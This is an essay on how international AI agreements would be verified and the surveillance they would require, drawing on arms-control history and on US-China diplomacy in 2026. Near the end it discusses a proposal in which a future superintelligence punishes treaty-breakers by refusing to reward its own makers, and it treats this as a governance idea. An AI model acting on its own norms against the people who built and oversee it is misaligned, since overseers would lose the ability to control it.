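The dispute resumed in July 2026, when a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published Plan A. The United States and China would track nearly all AI chips, put them in data centres that both countries can audit, and jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that it needs "just standard government regulation levers like auditing factories and imposing taxes". American makers of the sedative Xanax, for example, already have to register and accept inspections, yet the drug costs about $14 a month and most people never notice the rules.

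A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, focuses less on the chip factories than on the people who use AI. Inspectors would tap the data centres, making it "technically trivial for government to surveil basically anything that runs through AI inference", the everyday running of trained models. According to the post, Plan A would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations, or one chip for every 83,000 people. Another 100 million would carry a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would carry none.

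One of the plan's defenders replied that the plan would still work if far more use went unrecorded. That makes the most intrusive part optional, but a later government could just as easily remove the privacy guarantees and keep the taps. Alexander and the critic are both largely right, because the rules would regulate a few dozen companies but the equipment that enforces them could expose everyone else to surveillance.

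### One draft, clause by clause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text to test this on, and it is stricter than Plan A. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it.

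| Article | What it would require | What it watches |
|---|---|---|
| IV, training | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and no further training of existing models above 10²³. From 10²² upwards, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run | AI developers |
| V, chip clusters | Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored site | Machines and their owners |
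| VI, chip production | Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to the data centre | Chip companies |
| VII, chip use | Inspectors, cameras, meters and repeated samples of work. Chips that nobody can check stay off | Machines, and possibly users' data |
| VIII, research | Limits on research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Researchers |
| IX, checks on research | Interviews, tracking of researchers' jobs, and auditors inside high-risk organisations | Researchers |
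| X, intelligence | National spying, protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours | Suspected projects, and potentially anyone |
| XII, force | Sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Nothing new; it relies on the other articles |
| XIII, reviews | Officials test models that developers have trained legally | Models |

Most of these articles call for monitoring machines or companies, and none requires continuous monitoring of the public, so the draft would not create global surveillance in Bostrom's sense. Its reach would still be global, because members may use force against countries that never joined, and it encourages intelligence agencies to look for AI projects there.

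Both superpowers would also receive everything the technical body learned, unfiltered, so a French or Indian laboratory that opened its files to inspectors would in effect open them to American and Chinese intelligence.

The United States and China could each veto an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because they are the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and the council must approve each inspection by consensus. This article is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even there, no member requested one in the first 25 years. In practice, each superpower would have to rely on its spies, the least limited kind of watching in the table.

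The intrusive articles would take effect in stages. In one path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the two countries first make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and AI research. They then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. They bring in the limits on research only after testing their verification methods on each other. The incident-reporting channel that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote Plan A, have also moved towards a staged approach. Their *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that it may be good to begin with American rules and expand them into an international agreement later.

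### Owners of small clusters

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect almost no individuals. It would, however, affect a university department or start-up with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Finding these clusters would be harder than regulating them. The plan is to register every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years, although Article V gives countries only 120 days. Inspectors could find large sites through sales records, satellites and electricity use. For small ones, the most useful methods include monitoring the black market and running sting operations, in which police pretend to buy or sell chips.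 Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Alexander's comparison with Xanax fits the regulation of chip factories, but hunting for a few hidden servers would be more like policing cocaine. He says the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. How intrusive the draft became would depend a good deal on how hard governments tried to find the last few per cent of chips.

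Plan A would tolerate some hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government secretly using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Accepting that risk makes door-to-door searches unnecessary.

### Researchers whose ideas save compute

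The draft's limits on research are its most controversial part. They cover work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs, would remain unrestricted. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

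The number of people under observation depends on whom officials choose to include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. Millions of people have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing each of the 70,000 for an hour a year would take about 40 full-time interviewers, and interviewing 5 million people would take only about 3,000, so expense would not stop a government from including more people.

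If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could also immediately change which research was restricted. The change would stay in effect for 30 days before it needed the council's approval, so a scientist's legal project could become a crime partway through an experiment.

There are precedents, but they do not settle whether this is acceptable. Under an American law of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whether or not that person works for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this "born secret" rule violates free speech. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996 but did not keep it secret. In 1995 MIT Press published the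 source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book, which anybody could legally send abroad.

Methods for training AI are more like encryption than bombs, since many people understand them and a good idea fits in a few pages. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on an entirely different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. But most scientists obey the law and want to keep their jobs, so a ban could slow research a great deal without stopping it.

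### Why the draft limits research at all

Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but they argue that without the restriction, the rules would eventually have to cover home computers. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, slower than the sixfold rate in the previous section. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

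The draft sets its limit at 16 H100s. By its measure of computing speed, an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, counts as a third of an H100, so 48 of them reach the limit. If governments lowered the limit each year to keep the same ability out of reach, they would eventually have to monitor a single card.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the limit reaches one gaming card |
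|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.2 |
| Threefold | 3.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 9.5 |
| 1.2-fold | 21 |

The limit includes a safety margin, because 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues think models of that size are not yet dangerous. A hundredfold margin would add about four years at the threefold rate. A single card also has too little memory for a large model. Still, a halt lasting decades would need either an almost perfect ban on research or a willingness to inspect people's homes. Scher and colleagues call the second option "certainly not morally desirable".

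The draft therefore calls for monitoring tens of thousands of researchers to avoid monitoring millions of computer owners. Plan A would instead let methods improve and finish sooner. Alexander expects that stopping all improvement "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the plan aims to solve the safety problem with the help of controlled AI by about 2040. It would require companies to publish their methods so that everybody could see what their rivals were doing.

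Some supporters of a ban agree with their critics that monitoring may get harder. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that inspectors could monitor a ban on superintelligence today, but that within a few years the resources needed to build it may be too small to track. Miotti concludes that governments should act now. A critic could conclude that the ban will either fail or require a surveillance state. Both conclusions follow if the compute needed keeps falling, unless a short agreement can achieve its purpose first.

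As chips get cheaper, the rules would cover more people and businesses even if nobody changed them. Alexander says the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035, when many small businesses and some hobbyists could own them. The draft's ban on designing more efficient chips would slow the fall in price. Plan A would leave existing phones and laptops alone, but governments might tax consumer devices or require designs that cannot train AI if production were heading towards twice its present level.

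### Users of AI

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using the open-weight models they have already downloaded but would forbid extensive further training of them. Anyone could still make smaller changes, using fewer than 10²² operations, without telling an inspector.

The limit on clusters would affect users more than this suggests, because it also covers memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, while Kimi K3's files take up about 1,560. A person who kept the whole model in the memory of privately owned chips would break the rule even without training anything. Users could shrink the model to fit, or they could rent access to a monitored data centre and give up the privacy that leads many people to choose open-weight models.

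Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. That would not require searching anyone's computer, but people who wanted the newest AI would have to use data centres that governments could tap, which is why the critic links the ban to surveillance.

The greatest change since the draft appeared is that AI now helps build its successors. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. They warned that once AI could do much of the research itself, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. That warning already applies, so to enforce the ban on research today, inspectors would need some way to notice when a customer had put thousands of AI agents to work on better training methods.

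Inspectors enforcing the proposed agreements could examine only the largest accounts, because serious AI research uses a great deal of compute. They would not have to read everybody's conversations, such as those of a person asking about a rash. Companies already read some conversations, but this monitoring can flag the right person and still fail to prevent violence. OpenAI banned the account of a user who described gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police. They did not, and the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026.

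### A lighter scheme

A much lighter agreement would cover only the largest training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, above which auditors would check a developer's models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that rules can constrain frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check.

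The last column of the table describes a scheme limited to declaring and auditing the largest runs.

| Group | Draft superintelligence agreement | Plan A | Largest training runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Inspectors follow every AI chip | Registration and inspection | No new checks |
| Leading AI companies | Large training runs banned, medium ones approved in advance | Audits, published methods and a rising limit on capability | Audits, and pauses if the risk is too high |
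| Owners of small clusters | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents | AI chips move to licensed data centres | Unaffected |
| Researchers | Interviews, job tracking and bans on some work | Must publish methods; governments can ban some techniques | Affected only if their employer is |
| Users of AI services | Probably the largest accounts, now that AI can do research | Most use technically visible to governments | No new monitoring |
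| Users of open-weight models | May keep them, but not run the largest on private clusters | May keep them, but get no new ones after 2030 | Unaffected |

The lighter scheme does better in nearly every row because it attempts less. It could delay the most capable models, but it would not detect an undeclared training run unless somebody also tracked the chips. A fixed threshold would also become less effective each year. The scheme suits people who mainly fear what the leading companies will do in the next few years, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks one hidden project could end the world.

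An oversight scheme can intrude little on the public and still give officials too much discretion. Since June 2026 the United States has been setting up a process in which AI companies give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers such reviews reasonable but objects that the White House is keeping the framework secret. While officials were developing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. De Mooy would publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only the tests classified, as the government has long done for encryption and computer hardware.

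### Uranium, DNA and bank accounts

Advocates of these agreements cite nuclear inspections more than any other precedent. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and almost nobody outside the industry notices. But the amount of material a bomb needs has hardly changed. The IAEA has counted 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one since the 1970s, so its inspectors have never had to monitor smaller and smaller facilities to keep up. When the Soviet Union collapsed and the main worry became what weapons scientists knew, governments paid them to do peaceful work and kept track of where they were employed. Scher and colleagues recommend considering this approach for AI researchers, which would be gentler than prosecution.

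DNA screening is even less intrusive because it checks only what customers order. An equivalent for AI would check requests to run very large computing jobs, but it would miss a clever idea that needed only a small job.

Bank monitoring covers far more people. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Alexander finds it strange that people accept this but object to rules for data centres. Since January 2026, American rules have also required chip-makers to check some customers' identities, with little protest. These examples are a fair point against the claim that any monitoring leads to dictatorship.

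Banking also shows how a limit can come to cover more people without anyone deciding to extend it. In the early 1970s the United States began to require reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which was then about what a typical family earned in a year. Over the next 50 years prices rose about sevenfold but the limit stayed the same, so it came to cover people buying used cars. A limit of 16 chips would likewise cover more people as chips got cheaper, and the draft would let officials lower it without amending the treaty. The treaty could prevent much of this by including a minimum protection, such as a rule that inspectors may never monitor computers in private homes. Governments could remove that protection only by negotiating a new agreement in public.

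## Whether rivals can agree without trust or equality

The United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their arms treaties while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready to fire at the other. This seriously weakens the claim that peace must come before any agreement on AI. But some of their negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one treaty for almost twenty years, so enemies cannot agree on everything.

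### Treaties between enemies

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would have wide access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Negotiators never resolved this disagreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

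Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs and would always know how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up a real lead in return for a promise. More trust would have helped, but so would smaller steps that both sides took at the same time.

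In early 1963, months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks (August 2026) that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

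A hypothetical example supports his view. Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. Both chances are low, so inspectors would have needed intelligence about where to look either way.

The treaty that the two countries signed that August left out underground tests, and they then carried out well over a thousand of them.

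The SALT agreements of May 1972 also covered only what each side could check from outside. President Nixon signed them about two weeks after his forces mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, with Soviet ships in port. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside each missile. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their warhead totals rose through the 1970s.

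The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature six weeks before the SALT agreements, had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same until he visited their laboratories in 1991. So when nobody can check an agreement, a country may cheat partly because it wrongly assumes that its rival is cheating.

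IAEA inspectors check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Iraq signed the treaty, accepted inspections of the sites it had declared, and tried to enrich uranium at others. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though each country can choose whether to accept it. The treaty has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do.

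The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other most closely under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors worked around the clock outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile that it had developed after the inspections ended.

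| Agreement | Relations at the time | How each side could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Wartime alliance falling apart | Inspectors with wide access | No agreement |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Months after the Cuban Missile Crisis | Detection from outside | Testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Cold War | Inspectors, mainly at declared sites | Few new nuclear states, but Iraq cheated |
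| SALT, 1972 | Opposite sides in the Vietnam War | Satellites | Limits on launchers, more warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The same | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it secretly |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Improving quickly | Satellites and inspectors at factories | 2,692 missiles destroyed |

Peace was not a precondition for agreements that each side could check from outside. Those who think trust must come first can reply that the superpowers let inspectors into their missile factories only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. This objection is strong for AI, because satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing. But Soviet troops were still fighting American-armed rebels in Afghanistan when the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, so relations had to improve, but the two countries did not have to settle their conflicts first.

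### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive and usually leave both sides no safer, yet governments rarely agree to stop them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses the other could exploit in a war. Often no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

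They use Iraq in the 1990s as one of their cases. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the people who guarded Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included his security forces. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons years earlier. So Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspectors even when it had few weapons to hide.

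Democracies also worry about intrusive inspections. American negotiators had demanded that inspectors under the INF treaty be able to go anywhere at any time. They backed away once Gorbachev accepted in 1987, because Soviet inspectors could then have asked to see American defence plants.

A small model shows how the trade-off can rule out an agreement. Suppose a country would lose 20 points from an arms race, 50 from a rival's undetected cheating, and 50 from exposing its weak spots to the rival. Each cell in the table lists the chance of undetected cheating, the chance of harmful exposure, and the expected loss, in that order. The chances are invented.

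| Monitoring | Missiles in silos | Data centres with many uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 0%: loses 30 | 60%, 0%: loses 30 |
| Satellites | 10%, 5%: loses 7.5 | 50%, 5%: loses 27.5 |
| Some inspections | 5%, 20%: loses 12.5 | 25%, 20%: loses 22.5 |
| Full access | 1%, 40%: loses 20.5 | 1%, 40%: loses 20.5 |

With satellites, an agreement on silos is much better than an arms race. For data centres, the country would lose more points under an agreement with any level of monitoring than the 20 it would lose in a race, so it should refuse to sign even though both sides would like the race to stop.

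In the model, if relations were good enough that exposure meant a loss of only 10 points, full access to the data centres would have an expected loss of 4.5 points, and the country should sign. Better inspection methods can also lower the expected loss enough for the country to sign, even if relations don't improve. A method that left a 5 per cent chance of undetected cheating and only a 10 per cent chance of exposure would bring it down to 7.5 points.

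### Applying the theory to AI

Daley tests the theory on a modest agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute, but the agreement would not limit what either could build. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that would reveal any tampering, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips. The agreement would be meant to warn each side of what the other was doing, so that neither had to prepare for the worst.

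He draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles with biology. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and do not look like anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Large AI data centres fall between the two because they are as easy to find as silos, but one building may serve ordinary customers, scientists and spies.

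An inspector checking that a run stayed below the limit might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could turn its chips to military work and which sites its intelligence agencies use. Daley therefore wants inspections to be "filterable", meaning that the equipment separates evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected country can confirm what the inspectors kept.

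The INF Treaty used a simple filter of this kind. Russia could keep one missile, the SS-25, that resembled a banned one, the SS-20. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the closed canister, and the pattern showed whether it held one warhead, like the SS-25, or three, like the SS-20, without the inspectors having to see the warhead's design. The sealed clusters and network taps that engineers propose for AI would have to filter far more complicated evidence in a similar way. Daley calls it conjecture whether they could withstand a determined government.

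He adds a difficulty that did not arise with missiles. The AI that helps inspectors notice a forbidden run can also infer other things from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could keep the reports and study them later with better AI. In the model above, suppose a filter had cut the chance of exposure to 10 per cent. If better analysis raised that chance to 40 per cent, the expected loss would go from 7.5 back up to 22.5, and the country would want to leave the agreement. Deleting the records soon after each check would help if both sides could confirm the deletion.

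Politicians at home can also ask for more certainty than any verification method offers. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provided for a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents said a country could still hide very small tests.

Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. If a lead in AI would bring lasting supremacy, the leader has little reason to give its rival any warning. The American position in 1946 was similar. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, neither side could expect to win the race, and both were more willing to limit it.

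### Unequal treaties

Rough equality in weapons helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the SALT agreement in 1972. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States about 1,050, because the Americans had more bombers and more warheads on each missile. But the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one, and Soviet citizens were much poorer.

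The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and requires every other member to do without. About 190 countries have joined anyway. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea left in 2003.

The treaty entitles countries to peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, and the IAEA helps them use it in medicine and farming. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends copying this arrangement, and notes that the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons also supports peaceful chemistry. An AI agreement could likewise offer safe applications to countries that join.

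Sharing AI could be fairly cheap. One per cent of the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips would be about 200,000 chips, worth roughly 6 billion dollars at $30,000 each. Each of 150 countries would get about 1,350. But if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling sixfold a year, 1,350 chips could repeat one of today's frontier training runs in less than two years. A treaty that limits training would therefore do better to offer the use of finished models than to offer chips.

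China has tried to appeal to these countries. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in November 2025 that would set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

Technology was only part of the bargain, however. West Germany and Japan could give up nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia has since invaded it twice. A country that agrees not to build its own advanced AI may want protection against other people's AI more than a share of the profits, and it has good reason to ask how reliable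 that protection would be.

The unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have also caused problems. India called the treaty discriminatory, tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and in 2008 won an exemption that let it buy foreign nuclear technology without joining. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but still have their weapons. More than 90 countries have signed a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

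The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of AI computing capacity, so their agreement would matter far more at the start than anyone else's. Daley notes that, to work, an agreement would still need the cooperation of other countries that host chips or sell cloud services. Those few countries would have considerable bargaining power, and they are not the world's poorest. The countries with the best case for compensation are therefore the least able to insist on it. This is more an objection on grounds of justice than an obstacle to an agreement.

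### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to win lasting dominance with AI, its rivals will spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. This threat should deter every state from trying.

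The scheme doesn't require rivals to trust each other, but each must be able to see what the other is doing and attack it. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas these attacks would come before the rival had done any harm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could see enough of the other's progress for the scheme to work.

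Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better method may matter more. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had trained for much less than American companies had spent on comparable models. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to notice in time. A dozen or more American laboratories work on frontier models, with staff at many sites, and Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate. The same spying that shows how far a rival has got could also be used to steal its methods, so a country that discovered a spy could not be sure the spy was only monitoring its progress.

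Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a real bid for dominance. Its opponent's spies notice 80 per cent of real bids, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. About 70 per cent of their alarms would then be false. A government that attacked whenever the alarm sounded would have a 39 per cent chance of attacking without cause within five years, and it would still miss one real bid in five. Its rival would be running the same risks.

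Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes but has not reliably ended them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret programme, which IAEA inspectors later missed. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran installed more.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept part of the objection. They want rivals to talk to each other, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and eventually use AI to help verify each other's activities. So their plan, which was meant to work without an agreement, would work much better with one. The threat of sabotage may be most useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

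A more unusual suggestion is to let the AI punish cheaters. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this agreement from its training data and might refuse to reward people who had broken the treaty to build it. A government that thought this likely would have less reason to cheat. The proposal would take almost no resources, but like the hope that a peace treaty would dissuade a superintelligence from war, it works only if the system cares about such norms. A system that simply obeyed its makers would not, and many governments would prefer that kind, though Manheim thinks building one would be disastrous for its makers too.

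### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Most of what the American and Chinese governments have agreed about AI requires no inspection. Experts from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met regularly since 2019. They found that the two sides lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they wrote a glossary. They also agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launches, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed that principle in November 2024, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025).

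A government can agree to require human approval for nuclear launches without trusting its rival, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. The incentives are different for conventional weapons, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

Donald Trump and Xi set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording. The two versions are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that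 both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Trump did not want to go further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. The Baruch Plan faced the same difficulty. ChinaTalk estimates the American lead at only six or seven months, which is a weak reason to expect permanent supremacy.

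Shortly before that summit, two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group published more specific proposals, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson, of Brookings, would require a human decision before any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University, would add a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two armies could not use the term for different practices. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, such as one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistaking the response for an attack.

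A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and Chinese officials would not take American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, says Chinese officials wait until their leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Timothy Frudd (2026) reported in The Epoch Times that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included the agreement on military decisions. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts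 to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because a drone that fires after an officer presses a button looks the same from outside as one that fires by itself, and an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour is barely involved in any of them. The promise resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, but unlike the convention it has no written text.

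The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. But in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be useful practice for verification, and neither country would have to reveal a model.

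In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, researchers from the two countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discuss how to turn goals for AI into specific claims that a rival could check. They recommend that both countries help develop the checking methods, so that neither has to rely on equipment the other designed. They do not claim that the methods are ready.

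### Rival companies and the White House accord

The American AI companies are rivals too, and in September six technology executives signed an accord at the White House meant to get the companies to restrain themselves together. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States is less impressed. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The negotiator notes that the pact's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would delete both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer "will" when they promise to hold regular meetings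 about safety standards.

The SALT agreements were firmer than this accord, although the parties were enemies. They set numerical limits, and each government promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. An AI company has no comparable way to see whether its competitors are keeping to the accord. The external auditors could provide one if they published their findings in a common form, but the accord does not require them to.

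The companies do have an advantage the superpowers lacked, because they answer to a government. The accord's text leaves room for Congress to make it law, and a court could then fine a company that broke it. The companies would not have to trust each other, since each would know its competitors faced the same penalty. No court can penalize the United States or China this way, so each would have to check for itself that the other was complying.
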